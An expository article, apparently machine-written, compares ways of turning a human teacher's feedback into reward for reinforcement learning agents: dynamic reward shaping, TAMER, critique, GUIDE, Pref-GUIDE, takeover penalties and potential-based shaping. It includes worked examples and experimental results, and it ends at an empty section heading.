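# Human feedback as reward during reinforcement learning: dynamic reward shaping, TAMER and critiques compared

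## What a teacher's signal can mean to a learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment returns a number called a reward, and over many attempts the agent shifts towards the actions that bring in more reward. The agent needs no examples of correct behaviour, but it often needs a great many attempts. A person who watches the agent and signals when it is doing well or badly can reduce the number of attempts needed. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) traces this idea to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that people might teach a machine much as they teach a child.

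Three methods use a teacher's "good" or "bad" to train an agent, but each interprets it differently. In dynamic reward shaping, the teacher's approval is added to the reward from the environment. In TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), the agent learns to predict the teacher's approval and takes the action with the highest prediction. In critique, the teacher reviews a recording of the agent's behaviour and marks actions good or bad, and the agent then changes its behaviour to fit the marks.

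### States, rewards and Q-values

In a simple example, a robot starts in square 1 of a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a charging dock in square 5. The robot's *state* is the square it is in. It has two *actions*, left and right, and going left from square 1 hits the wall and leaves it in square 1. The *task reward*, written R, is 10 for the move that reaches the dock and 0 for every other move. This reward defines the task, since nothing else makes the dock better than square 2. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and the best policy here is to go right everywhere.

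Without discounting, a robot that wanders earns the same 10 as one that goes straight to the dock. Discounting multiplies a future reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later. The *Q-value* of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking that action in that state. If the robot heads straight for the dock afterwards, the correct Q-values of "right" are 10 in square 4, 9 in square 3, 8.1 in square 2 and 7.29 in square 1. "Left" in square 3 is worth only 7.29, because the detour delays the dock by two steps. An agent with correct Q-values only has to take the action with the highest one.

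A new agent has no such values and must build them from experience. SARSA, a standard learning rule, does so after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

SARSA stands for state, action, reward, state, action. The agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r, reaches state s′ and picks its next action, a′. It then makes a new estimate of the first action's value, r + γ Q(s′, a′), which is the reward received plus the discounted estimate of future reward. Subtracting the old estimate, Q(s, a), gives an error, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the agent corrects at once. Q-learning, a related method, replaces Q(s′, a′) with the highest Q-value available in s′. With either method, the agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value but sometimes picks at random, because otherwise it might never try a better action.

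### Why the task reward teaches slowly

Every Q-value starts at zero, and α is 0.5. The robot's first difficulty is finding the dock, because the reward is *sparse*. Every reward is 0 until the robot gets there, so the updates change nothing and it wanders. If it picks left and right with equal chance, it needs 20 moves on average to get from square 1 to the dock, against 4 by the direct route. The average grows roughly with the square of the distance, reaching 10,100 moves when the dock is 100 squares away.

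Delay causes a second problem. When the robot first reaches the dock, only Q(4, right) changes, from 0 to 5. The moves that got the robot to square 4 get no credit. If it goes straight to the dock on later runs, Q(3, right) rises to 2.25 on the second run and Q(2, right) to 1.01 on the third. Q(1, right) stays at zero until the fourth run, when it reaches 0.46. The reward's effect spreads back one square per run, so if the dock were 100 squares away, it would take 100 direct runs to change the value at the start.

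*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which earlier action a reward was for. Eligibility traces speed it up by keeping a fading record of recent actions and giving each a share of every new correction, with smaller shares for older actions. But this can also credit or blame actions that had no part in the outcome. In *Eligibility Traces*, Valenzano and McIlraith use the example of a grid with a cliff, where each step gives a reward of −1 and a fall gives −1000. A method that values each state by everything that came after it gives every state on the path to a fall a value of roughly −1000, including those where the agent was still safe.

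Real tasks have the same problems on a larger scale. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) gives the example of a robot hand whose success registers only after it has finished reaching, grasping and placing.

With the task reward alone, the value of the robot's first step to the right stays at zero until the fourth run, but a person watching the corridor can see the dock and say "good" right after that step. Knox and Stone (2009) built TAMER on this observation in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. An attentive teacher considers the long-term effects of an action before responding, and responds soon after it. The agent then has to search only the last few moments, rather than its whole history, for the action the signal was about. This argument assumes that the teacher pays attention and understands the task.

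### Three readings of "good"

Suppose the robot steps right from square 1 on its first run and the teacher presses a button that sends +1. The robot needs a rule for using that number. In *Teaching a robot to perform task through imitation and on-line feedback*, León, Morales and colleagues (2011) contrast their voice-trained robot arm with earlier work on this point. Their user could speak at any time during learning, and the feedback went directly into the reward, whereas critique altered a policy and TAMER modelled a human reward function.

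Their method, dynamic reward shaping, uses the simplest rule and treats the +1 as extra reward. The arm learns from R = R_RL + R_user, the ordinary task reward plus the value assigned to the user's words. It is "dynamic" because the extra reward changes while the agent learns. In the corridor, r becomes 0 + 1 and Q(1, right) jumps to 0.5 on the first step of the first run. The learning rule then handles the praise like any other reward and passes its value back to earlier moves. Suppose the robot later steps left from square 2 into square 1, with "right" as its next action. Q(2, left) rises from 0 to 0.225, although the teacher has never praised going left. Najar and Chetouani note that, in general, feedback that enters as reward has effects beyond the last action performed. This helps when the praise marks a place worth reaching, but it misleads the agent when the teacher only meant that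 the move was right.

TAMER treats the +1 as a label for the pair "square 1, right" and adjusts a function Ĥ(s, a), its model of human reward, to predict that label. With the same step size of 0.5, Ĥ(1, right) moves from 0 to 0.5. This equals the Q-value above, but it predicts only the reward the teacher would give for this move and includes nothing for what comes later. The update therefore passes no value back to the earlier move, "left" in square 2. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward, without adding up future human reward. Knox and Stone argue that the teacher has already considered the future when judging recent behaviour. The signal labels that behaviour directly and so already defines a policy, which they say would make a full reinforcement learning calculation on top of it wasted work.

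Learning from labels is supervised learning, which fits a function to examples with known answers and needs no task reward. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes many robot-control methods of this kind, in which the environment supplies no reward and the agent learns a model of the teacher's reward. The agent can keep using this model after the teacher leaves. However, the teacher alone decides what counts as good. TAMER can learn any behaviour its model can represent, but the teacher's knowledge limits how well it performs by an outside standard.

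In critique, "good" is a judgement that should change the policy directly, so the robot in square 1 should choose "right" more often. Najar and Chetouani's survey gives one simple rule for this. The agent keeps a preference for each action and turns the preferences into probabilities. It multiplies each piece of feedback by the learning rate and adds the result to the preference for the action the feedback was about. With both preferences at zero, the robot goes right half the time. After a single +1 with α = 0.5, it goes right 62% of the time, and the task reward is unchanged. León and colleagues point to two more complex critique systems. In one, by Brenna Argall, Brett Browning and Manuela Veloso, a robot derives a policy from demonstrations and a teacher then modifies it by critiquing. In the other, by Kshitij Judah and colleagues, the teacher's marks are part of the function that the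 agent optimises to learn its policy.

The term "critique" has a broad and a narrow sense. Najar and Chetouani use it for any evaluation of an agent's actions, which would include TAMER's button presses. In the narrow sense, the teacher marks a recorded run of the agent's current policy, and the agent practises alone on the task reward between marking sessions.

The right reading depends on how people teach. Adding the signal to the reward assumes that the teacher's numbers share a scale with the task's rewards, but a +1 means something different in a task with a reward of 10 than in one with a reward of 1000. Treating the signal as a label assumes that the teacher judges an action's later consequences competently and means roughly the same thing by "good" from one hour to the next. Treating it as a judgement of the policy requires the least information from the number, since its sign may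 be enough.

Some evidence counts against treating praise as an ordinary reward. Bahrpeyma cites MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), who found that teachers judge an agent against its current behaviour, so the same action earns different feedback at different levels of skill, which a fixed reward function cannot reproduce. In 2009, Knox and Stone suspected, but had not tested, that teachers raise their standards as the agent improves, so they recommended a model that can keep updating. I expect this drift to hurt TAMER less than it hurts methods that simply add feedback to the reward, but TAMER's model will still lag behind the teacher's changing standards.

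However the agent interprets the teacher's signal, it still has to try different actions, because it can't tell from "bad" which action would be better or from "good" whether a better one exists.

### Adding, replacing and guiding

Bahrpeyma sorts methods by what happens to the task reward, R. In *dynamic reward shaping proper*, the agent learns from R + F, where F is an extra term added to the task reward. In *reward replacement*, a learned or generated reward takes the place of R. In *guidance*, the agent's reward does not change, and the help affects something else, such as the choice of action. A further class moves existing reward between time steps or rescores a run under a different goal, but none of the three methods here does that. These categories are Bahrpeyma's own rather than settled terms of the field.

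The method León and colleagues used to train their arm belongs to the adding class. Bahrpeyma puts TAMER under replacement, because the agent maximises predicted human reward instead of a task reward. Bahrpeyma's table does not list critique among the human-feedback methods, but critique fits the definition of guidance because the teacher's marks act on the policy and do not change the reward function R.

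The classes matter because they determine which guarantees can apply to a method. Known theorems give conditions under which extra reward leaves the best policies for the task unchanged, but they apply directly only when that reward is added to the task's own. If the teacher's signal replaces the task reward, someone must first prove a link between the replacement and the original task. For example, if a teacher uses TAMER to train the corridor robot to sit in square 3, TAMER has worked as designed even though the robot fails to reach the dock. Even for additive methods, the theory has seldom been applied to live teachers. None of the additive methods in Bahrpeyma's table gets its extra reward from a person reacting during learning, but Bahrpeyma presents the table as a representative selection, so such methods may exist outside it.

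By this classification, plain TAMER is not reward shaping, even though the paper that introduced it has "shaping" in its title, because the word has two meanings. The older comes from B. F. Skinner's work on animal learning, where a trainer shapes behaviour by rewarding closer and closer approximations to the target. In the corridor, that would mean praising any step to the right at first, later only arrival at square 3, and finally only the dock. Knox and Stone use the word in this sense. The narrower meaning, common in reinforcement learning, requires combining the human signal with the environment's reward, and Knox and Stone stress that TAMER does *not* do this. Najar and Chetouani use the term more broadly still, for any way of incorporating advice into an agent's learning. A claim that "shaping preserves the optimal policy" therefore needs checking against the sense its writer intended.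 The theorems behind it apply to rewards added in particular forms, and they guarantee nothing for a teacher who shapes an agent in Skinner's sense.

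## Adding the teacher's reward to the task reward

Dynamic reward shaping adds the teacher's reward to the task reward in each update and leaves the rest of the learning agent unchanged. Bahrpeyma calls the added term dynamic only if information that arrives after learning has begun can change it. A teacher who watches the robot and reacts supplies a dynamic term, but one who scored every square of the corridor in advance supplies a static term, even if they read out the scores during learning. In both cases, the agent trains on the sum of the two rewards, but only the task reward measures how well it does the task.

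Most of the design work is in converting a person's reaction into a number and deciding how large that number should be relative to the task reward. An early system did this with a table of spoken words, and a more recent one uses the position of a computer mouse.

### Teaching a robot by voice

*Dynamic Reward Shaping* (Ana Tenorio-Gonzalez, Eduardo Morales and Luis Villaseñor-Pineda, 2010) describes a method designed for people with no training in robotics. The teacher talks to the robot while it practises, and a speech recogniser picks out words from a fixed vocabulary of about 250 words, according to Morales's slides on the work (2011).

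At any step the teacher may name an action, such as "left" or "forward", and the robot carries it out instead of the one it had chosen. The teacher may also rate the result. "Goal" is worth +100, "excellent" +50, "good" +10, "bad" −10 and "terrible" −50. Short phrases such as "not that way" also have values.

One attempt at the task is an *episode*, and the procedure runs as follows:

1. Before learning starts, the teacher may talk the robot through the whole task. This spoken demonstration, which the papers call a trace, gives the robot some experience before it explores alone.
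2. At each step, the robot chooses an action from its Q-values.
3. If the teacher names a different action, the robot takes that one.
4. The environment returns the task reward, and the program adds the value of whatever the teacher has just said. If the teacher says nothing, it adds 0.
5. The robot updates its Q-values with the sum and goes on to the next step.

When the teacher is silent, the robot continues with ordinary reinforcement learning, so the teacher can speak often at first and rarely later. The robot learns with Sarsa(λ), according to Tenorio Gonzalez's master's thesis on the method, *Instrucción de tareas a un robot con retroalimentación en línea*. Sarsa(λ) is SARSA with eligibility traces, and the parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how large a share of each correction goes to earlier actions.

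### One update, with and without the teacher

Suppose the robot takes an action whose Q-value is 0. The step costs −1, and the next action has a Q-value of 5. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount of 0.9, the update without feedback is

0 + 0.1 × (−1 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 0.35

If the teacher says "good", the reward becomes −1 + 10 = 9 and the new Q-value is 1.35. The other words work in the same way:

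| Word the recogniser reports | Reward in the update | New Q-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | −1 | 0.35 |
| "good" | 9 | 1.35 |
| "excellent" | 49 | 5.35 |
| "bad" | −11 | −0.65 |
| "terrible" | −51 | −4.65 |

If the recogniser mistakes "good" for "bad", the Q-value falls to −0.65. Untried actions in that state still have a value of 0, so the robot now prefers them to the action the teacher praised. If the robot tries that action again, a single correctly recognised "good" raises its value to 0.77. But the robot is now less likely to try it, so correcting the error depends on exploration or on the teacher naming the action.

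Occasional errors weaken the signal but don't destroy it. If 20% of the "goods" arrive as "bads", the average value of the word drops from 10 to 6, and the average update is 0.95, still well above the 0.35 the robot would get from silence. At an error rate of 50%, the average value is 0 and the teacher adds only noise, with each update either 1.35 or −0.65. It is harsh to assume that every error turns "good" into "bad", since a real recogniser will often confuse "good" with something less damaging.

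Eligibility traces then apply part of each correction to earlier actions. With λ = 0.5, the previous action gets 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of the correction, so a "good" raises the latest action's value by 0.61 and the previous action's by 0.27. This helps when the teacher speaks a moment late, but the error from a misheard word also spreads to earlier actions in the same proportions.

The values in the vocabulary are large compared with the task reward. One "good" cancels the penalty for ten steps, and two "excellents" add as much reward as the word "goal". León, Tenorio and Morales, in *Human Interaction for Effective Reinforcement Learning*, note that a teacher who keeps praising certain states can create new goals for the robot. They present this as useful, and it is if the teacher wants a new goal. A teacher who only wants to speed up learning of the old task needs the added rewards to leave the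 best policy unchanged, and whether they do depends on their form.

### Shorter episodes, but hardly fewer

Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues tested the method on four navigation tasks with a simulated Pioneer, a small wheeled research robot. They repeated each experiment three times. The speech recogniser made errors on about 20% of what the teacher said. Morales's slides give the averages for all four combinations of demonstration and feedback. The last column divides the average time by the average number of episodes.

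| Condition | Time to learn (minutes) | Episodes | Minutes per episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 92.54 | 9.5 | 9.7 |
| Demonstration only | 38.11 | 9 | 4.2 |
| Feedback only | 24.08 | 10 | 2.4 |
| Demonstration and feedback | 17.13 | 7.75 | 2.2 |

Feedback alone cut the learning time by 74%, although the robot still needed about ten episodes for its policy to settle, slightly more than without a teacher. Almost all of the gain came from shorter episodes, which took a quarter of the time. A plausible reason is that an untrained robot spends most of an early episode wandering, and a teacher who says "left" at the right moment ends the wandering.

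The method's apparent benefit therefore depends on whether it is measured in time or episodes. A fourfold saving in time is large on a physical robot, because running the robot wears out its motors and occupies a person. Measured in episodes, the method has almost no benefit. Plain learning needed the fewest episodes of any condition in two of the four tasks: six compared with seven on task 2, and seven compared with ten or more on task 4.

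The experiment tested every combination of feedback and demonstration, so their effects can be separated. A demonstration alone cut the learning time by 59%. Adding feedback to a demonstration cut the remaining time by a further 55%, from 38.11 to 17.13 minutes, whereas adding a demonstration to feedback saved only 29%. Feedback therefore contributed more, though the benefits overlap, presumably because both keep the robot from wandering. On task 4, adding a demonstration to feedback gave no further benefit. The robot learned in 23.43 minutes with feedback alone and 24.61 with both, a difference too small to mean much with three repetitions.

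The demonstration did save the teacher work. With feedback alone, the teacher intervened 84 times on average, about once every 17 seconds. After a demonstration, the average fell to 42, about once every 24 seconds. The teacher has to choose between spending a few minutes demonstrating the task at the start and intervening twice as many times later.

On task 2 the team also measured how the recognition errors affected learning. After a demonstration, learning took 13 minutes and 34 interventions with the usual errors, compared with 7.6 minutes and 39 interventions with error-free feedback. Errors in about a fifth of the teacher's words added roughly 70% to the learning time, although the robot still learned the task.

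When half of the feedback was wrong, the slides report 66.4 minutes and 187 interventions. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a 50% error rate removes all the information from praise. But the slides give the same 66.4 minutes for plain learning on task 2, so one of the two entries may be a copying error. They also give 20.51 minutes for task 2 without feedback, which matches neither plain learning nor the 16.07 minutes for a demonstration alone. The averages across four tasks are more trustworthy than any figure for a single task.

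Tenorio Gonzalez reports that the robot learned navigation tasks and one handling task much faster with a teacher than without one, and ended up with "very similar policies" either way.

### A robot arm with a novice teacher

León and colleagues moved the method to a real robot arm in 2011. The arm had to pick up an object and put it down somewhere else, starting each episode from a random position. A person first demonstrated the task with their own arm while a Kinect depth camera tracked their hand. The program described each moment by the hand's direction from the target (up or down, right or left, front or back) and its distance in each of these three dimensions, on a five-point scale from "very far" to "over". This gives at most 1,000 states. Because every state is relative to the target, the program can use a human arm's demonstration without translating it into robot coordinates, and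 the policy still applies when the object moves.

The demonstrations set the initial Q-values, and the arm then improved on them with Q-learning. The task reward was 100 for reaching the goal, −10 for leaving the working area and −1 for any other step. In some conditions, the arm also practised in a simulator for a few seconds between real episodes. In the last condition, the teacher spoke to the arm as it practised, and the words had the reward values given above.

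| Condition | Total time (seconds) | Saving over the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 16,169 | |
| Demonstration added | 11,357 | 30% |
| Simulation added | 7,055 | 38% |
| Feedback added | 3,562 | 50% |

The whole package reduced training from four and a half hours to one, with the teacher's spoken feedback accounting for the last step, from 7,055 to 3,562 seconds. About 26 seconds of simulated practice in total went with a saving of more than an hour on the real arm. León and colleagues always added feedback last and never tested it alone, so we can't tell from their results what it would have done for an arm with no demonstration. With a demonstration already in place, live feedback roughly halved the remaining training time on both this arm and the robot in the navigation experiment.

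An earlier version of the study, *Teaching a Robot New Tasks through Imitation and Feedback* (León, Morales and colleagues, 2011), used smaller rewards, with "good" worth 5 and "excellent" worth 10, and repeated each experiment 20 times. Adding feedback cut the total time from 9,468 to 5,481 seconds, a saving of 42%. The two versions also differ in other ways, including how the arm's movements worked, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reward size, but it does show that the benefit did not depend on one particular set of reward values.

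The later paper by León and colleagues adds that the person who taught the arm had no background in computing and had never worked with robots or machine learning. The results are averages over 12 repetitions. In 100 tests with new positions, the trained arm completed the task 88 times. In seven tests it reached both positions but failed to grasp the object or dropped it, and in five it missed one of the positions. This is encouraging for a first-time teacher, although we can't tell from one person how much the results would vary between teachers.

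In the same paper, about 60% of the teacher's interventions were commands and 40% were qualifiers. A command changes what the robot does next, which Bahrpeyma would class as guidance, while a qualifier changes the reward. Neither experiment tested qualifiers alone, so the savings can only be attributed to the two combined. If commands explain most of the shorter episodes, the added reward may have contributed less than the name "dynamic reward shaping" suggests.

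People who have only a reward button tend to use it to steer the agent's next action as well as to judge its last one, as Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal found with their teachers. This is a practical reason to also give people a separate way to name an action, so that they can use the reward only for judging.

### Continuous ratings in place of words

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, removed the commands and asked the teacher for nothing but a rating. The teacher hovers a mouse over a window, and its position gives a value between −1 and 1 at every decision the agent makes. The program adds the rating to the environment's reward:

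r_t = rating_t + environment reward_t

Any standard learning algorithm can use the sum of the two rewards. Zhang and colleagues chose DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), which uses one neural network to choose an action and another to estimate its Q-value. DDPG suits tasks with continuous actions, such as setting an angle, where a table of Q-values would be impossible.

In the Find Treasure task, the agent searches a maze it can see only in part, and gets +10 for reaching the treasure and −1 for every step. If the teacher rates a step 0.6, the agent learns from a reward of −0.4, and if the teacher rates it −0.6, from −1.6. Ratings can't exceed 1, so an ordinary step never earns more than 0, and the agent gains nothing by lingering where the teacher approves of it. In the voice system, by contrast, a "good" turned the same −1 into +9.

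Hovering also produces more feedback. The agent receives a rating about every half second, so ten minutes of teaching produce some 1,200 ratings, compared with 84 interventions in the navigation experiment. Because the teacher rates continuously, the program can correct for delay by assigning each rating to what the agent was doing one second earlier, or two seconds earlier in a bowling game. Zhang and colleagues chose these delays after trying the tasks themselves and used them for every teacher.

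Nobody can rate an agent indefinitely, so while the teacher is rating, the system trains a separate neural network to predict the rating from the state and the action. It holds back one run in five to check that the network isn't just memorising. When the teacher leaves, the network's predictions replace the ratings in the sum. This network resembles TAMER's model of human reward, but here the agent treats each prediction as one more reward and estimates the long-run total.

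### Fifty teachers and three games

Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 adults with no training in the tasks or the algorithms. Each rated agents for ten minutes in three games: the bowling game, Find Treasure, and a one-on-one hide-and-seek where the agent had to catch a moving opponent. Training then continued for ten minutes with the stand-in. For comparison, the team ran DDPG with only the environment's reward, a second standard learning algorithm, and a version of Deep TAMER (TAMER with neural networks) adapted to continuous actions. They also trained agents on a detailed reward that experts had designed for the two maze games.

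All methods did about equally well in bowling, but the agents rated by teachers did better in the mazes, where rewards are sparse. Agents trained with the 15 teachers who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests reached success rates up to 30% higher than plain DDPG and matched its level in half the training time. Averaged over all 50 teachers, the rated agents still beat plain DDPG by a large margin and Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points.

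This is better evidence for adding reward than either voice experiment, because the ratings were the main difference between the rated agents and the plain DDPG agents. Both groups used the same learning algorithm, and nobody steered them. Part of the gain seems to come from exploration. After two minutes of feedback in Find Treasure, the rated agents uncovered the maze faster than the plain ones, though both groups reached similar rates by the end of training.

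The 40-point lead over Deep TAMER is harder to interpret. The Deep TAMER agents received separate positive or negative signals instead of continuous ratings, used a different rule for matching late feedback to actions, and did not learn from the environment's reward at all. Any of these differences could explain the lead, so the lead doesn't show that adding a teacher's reward is generally better than modelling it.

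Results also depended on the teacher. Scores on the cognitive tests correlated with how well the trained agents performed, and tests of mentally rotating and fitting shapes were the best predictors. In hide-and-seek, people with faster reflexes tended to train better agents. The fixed one-second correction may explain this, because it best suits people who react quickly and steadily. A method that works well on average may therefore work poorly for a particular teacher.

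The evidence for the stand-in is weaker. Zhang and colleagues inspected its ratings of unseen runs and found them sensible, but that is a less rigorous test than comparing agents that trained with the stand-in to agents that continued without it. The stand-in also learns from ratings whose meaning may have changed during the session.

### From ratings to comparisons

Ji and Chen (2025) aimed to fix this last problem in *Pref-GUIDE*. They searched the recordings of the same 50 teachers for pairs of moments, at least 100 time steps apart, in which the agent was doing nearly the same thing. The ratings often differed widely. Ji and Chen conclude that teachers change their standards, rewarding the agent for exploring early on and later expecting it to head for the target. Lapses of attention would also produce some of this variation. The pattern was less clear in bowling.

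A network that learns to predict raw ratings can learn the wrong preference when the teacher's expectations rise. Suppose that in minute 2 a teacher gives +0.1 to an agent that stalls and +0.6 to one that searches. By minute 9 the teacher expects more and gives searching only −0.2. If the agent mostly stalled early and mostly searched late, the network sees many stalls at +0.1 and many searches at −0.2, so it learns that stalling is better, even though the teacher never thought so.

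Pref-GUIDE avoids this by comparing only ratings that are close together in time. It works on the stored ratings, so the teacher does nothing new:

1. Take ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds, along with the short clip of behaviour that each one refers to.
2. Compare every pair of clips in this window, which makes 45 comparisons. The clip with the higher rating wins and the label is 1 or 0.
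3. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the full range, call the pair a tie and label it 0.5. On a scale from −1 to 1 the threshold is 0.1, so 0.60 against 0.55 is a tie.
4. Move the window along by one rating and repeat.

A session of 1,200 ratings gives 1,191 windows and 53,595 comparisons, but only 10,755 of these are distinct because neighbouring windows overlap. The overlap is useful because it gives more weight to comparisons between clips that are closer together in the sequence. A pair of adjacent clips appears in up to nine windows, while a pair nine places apart appears in only one.

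A neural network then learns a reward for each clip that agrees with the labels. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula that turns two scores into the probability that one beats the other:

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If clip A has a reward of 0.5 and clip B a reward of 0, the model gives A a 62% chance of winning the comparison. Training pushes the two rewards further apart if A is labeled the winner, and pulls them together if the label is a tie. Clips from minute 2 are never compared with clips from minute 9, so a slow change in the teacher's standards does little harm.

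### Pooling the teachers

Comparisons don't help with a teacher who is careless throughout. In Ji and Chen's second step, all 50 networks, one per teacher, vote on every pair of clips. Each network adds 1 if it rates A higher, 0.5 if it rates the clips equally, and 0 if it rates B higher. If 35 rate A higher, 5 rate the clips equally and 10 rate B higher, the label is 37.5 / 50 = 0.75. A final network learns from these averaged labels and becomes the stand-in.

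Ji and Chen started from the agents that the 50 people had already trained and changed only what happened after the teacher left. Training continued for 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in each maze game. With the 15 teachers who had the best test scores, comparisons from a single teacher beat the original stand-in in all three games. With all 50 teachers, the comparisons did slightly worse than the stand-in in Find Treasure, so the conversion to comparisons works only if the ratings are reasonably good. Voting gave the best results in both groups. In the two maze games, it beat the expert-designed reward, which Zhang and colleagues had treated as an upper bound for their method.

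In further runs, performance dropped when Ji and Chen removed the five-second window, and again when they removed the ties. A single network trained on everyone's comparisons did better than their voting method in bowling but worse in both mazes. A simple majority vote, which ignores how many networks disagreed, did worse in all three games.

The vote seems to work because individual mistakes cancel out, leaving what most teachers agree on. It does not work by finding the best teachers, since the 15 with the highest test scores make up 30% of the group and supplied about 30% of the winning votes.

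The training curves don't show how much human time these results required. An agent with its own teacher uses ten minutes of one person's time, while an agent trained on the vote in Find Treasure uses ten minutes from each of 50 people, or more than eight hours of rating. That is reasonable for a task that many agents will have to learn, since they can all use the final network. For a household robot with one owner, the single-teacher results are the relevant ones, and those still depend on how well the owner teaches.

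### Taking a penalty from a correction

A teacher who takes control of a robot has already expressed a judgement, and a program can turn it into a reward without asking for a rating. *Res-HIL* (2026) does this for robot hands with a sparse task reward. When a person takes over, the program goes back through the last few steps the robot took on its own and subtracts a penalty from each:

new reward at step t − i = old reward − λ_int × ρ^i, for i = 0, 1, …, I − 1

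Here t is the last step before the takeover, I is the number of steps to penalise, λ_int is the largest penalty, and ρ sets how quickly the penalty shrinks for earlier steps. With λ_int = 0.4, ρ = 0.5 and I = 3, the penalty is 0.4 for the last step, 0.2 for the one before it and 0.1 for the one before that. Earlier steps get smaller penalties because it is less certain that they had anything to do with the takeover.

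The design explicitly addresses scale, which the voice system left to its word table. The designers set λ_int relative to the task reward, so that a takeover counts against the robot without outweighing the reward for success. They also limit the total penalty in episodes with many takeovers, because otherwise a successful run could score worse than one that fails without help. The weak point is the assumption that a takeover means the robot was doing badly. A teacher who steps in out of caution, or to save time, penalises actions that may have been good.

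## Checking that added rewards do not change the task

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used Sarsa(λ), the same learning rule as the voice-trained robot, to train an agent to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent received extra reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away from it. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites their account that the bicycle kept circling its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres. The agent gained extra reward on the half of each circle that headed towards the goal and lost none on the other half. The learning rule worked correctly, but the policy with the largest total reward never reached the goal.

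A teacher who praises progress and otherwise keeps quiet gives a robot the same kind of reward.

### A loop worth more than the goal

Suppose a robot's route to its goal passes through square A and then square B. Each time the robot moves from A to B, the teacher says "good", which adds a reward of 10. The praise is correct because the move brings the robot closer to the goal. When the robot goes back to A, the teacher says nothing. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, other moves give none, and the discount is 0.9.

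A robot that shuttles between A and B for ever earns 10, then 0, then 10 discounted by two steps, and so on:

10 + 0.81 × 10 + 0.81² × 10 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.81) = 52.6

A goal seven steps away is worth 100 × 0.9⁶ = 53.1, and one eight steps away is worth 47.8. The loop is therefore worth more than the goal's own reward whenever the goal is eight or more steps away. If we also count the +10 that the robot collects once on its way through B on the direct route, the loop is worth more only when the goal is ten or more steps away.

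The result also depends on how much of the route the teacher praises. If every step towards the goal earned +10, the direct route would be worth at least 100 from any distance, and the loop would never be worth more. The problem arises when the teacher praises one stretch but not the rest, which can easily happen when a teacher gets tired or thinks the robot has understood.

Saying "bad", worth −10, each time the robot returns to A reduces the value of the loop to (10 − 0.9 × 10) / (1 − 0.81) = 5.3 but doesn't eliminate it. The penalty comes one step after the praise, so discounting shrinks it to 9. To cancel the praise exactly, the penalty has to be 10 / 0.9 = 11.1.

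The loop is now worth only 5.3, so this robot does better to collect the +10 praise once and go on to the goal. But that single +10 can still change its route. Suppose a shortcut that avoids B takes five steps and the route through B takes six. Without the praise, the shortcut is worth 65.6 and the longer route 59.0. With the praise, the longer route is worth 69.0, so the robot takes it. To leave the task unchanged, the program must take the praise back on the way to the goal as well as on the way back to A.

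### Potential-based shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of added reward in 1999 that does this automatically. The designer gives every state s a fixed score, Φ(s), called its *potential*. The added reward for moving from s to s′ is the discounted change in that score:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Giving A a potential of 0 and B a potential of 11.1 reproduces the exact penalty. Moving from A to B gives a reward of 0.9 × 11.1 − 0 = 10, and moving back gives 0 − 11.1 = −11.1.

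The terms cancel along any path. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each state in between appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, so only the potentials at the two ends of the path remain. The starting potential is the same whatever the robot does next. The final term shrinks towards zero on an endless path and equals zero on a path that ends in a state with a potential of 0. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's total by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In terms of Q-values, shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change. Klassen adds that the identity holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped task is also nearly optimal for the original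 one.

The theorem depends on some conditions:

- The potential is bounded, depends only on the state and stays fixed during learning.
- The shaping formula uses the same discount factor as the agent's update rule.
- The discount is below 1. If it equals 1, every policy must be certain to reach a final state eventually.
- In tasks that end, final states have a potential of 0, or at least one that doesn't depend on the robot's actions. Marek Grześ showed in 2017 that breaking this rule can change what the agent learns.

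Under the last condition, if the goal comes straight after B, the final move carries an added reward of 0 − 11.1 = −11.1. This offsets the earlier praise just as the robot succeeds. No sensible teacher would penalize a robot for reaching the goal, so a program has to compute the added reward from scores.

Ng and his co-authors also proved that, without knowledge of how the environment responds to actions, no added reward outside the potential-based form is certain to leave the task unchanged if it depends only on the transition. Bahrpeyma cautions that a reward of another form can still be harmless in a particular task, but this has to be shown separately. The ratings that Zhang and colleagues added to the task reward and the takeover penalties in Res-HIL do not have the potential-based form, so the theorem does not show that either is harmless.

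### What a good potential does, and what a bad one costs

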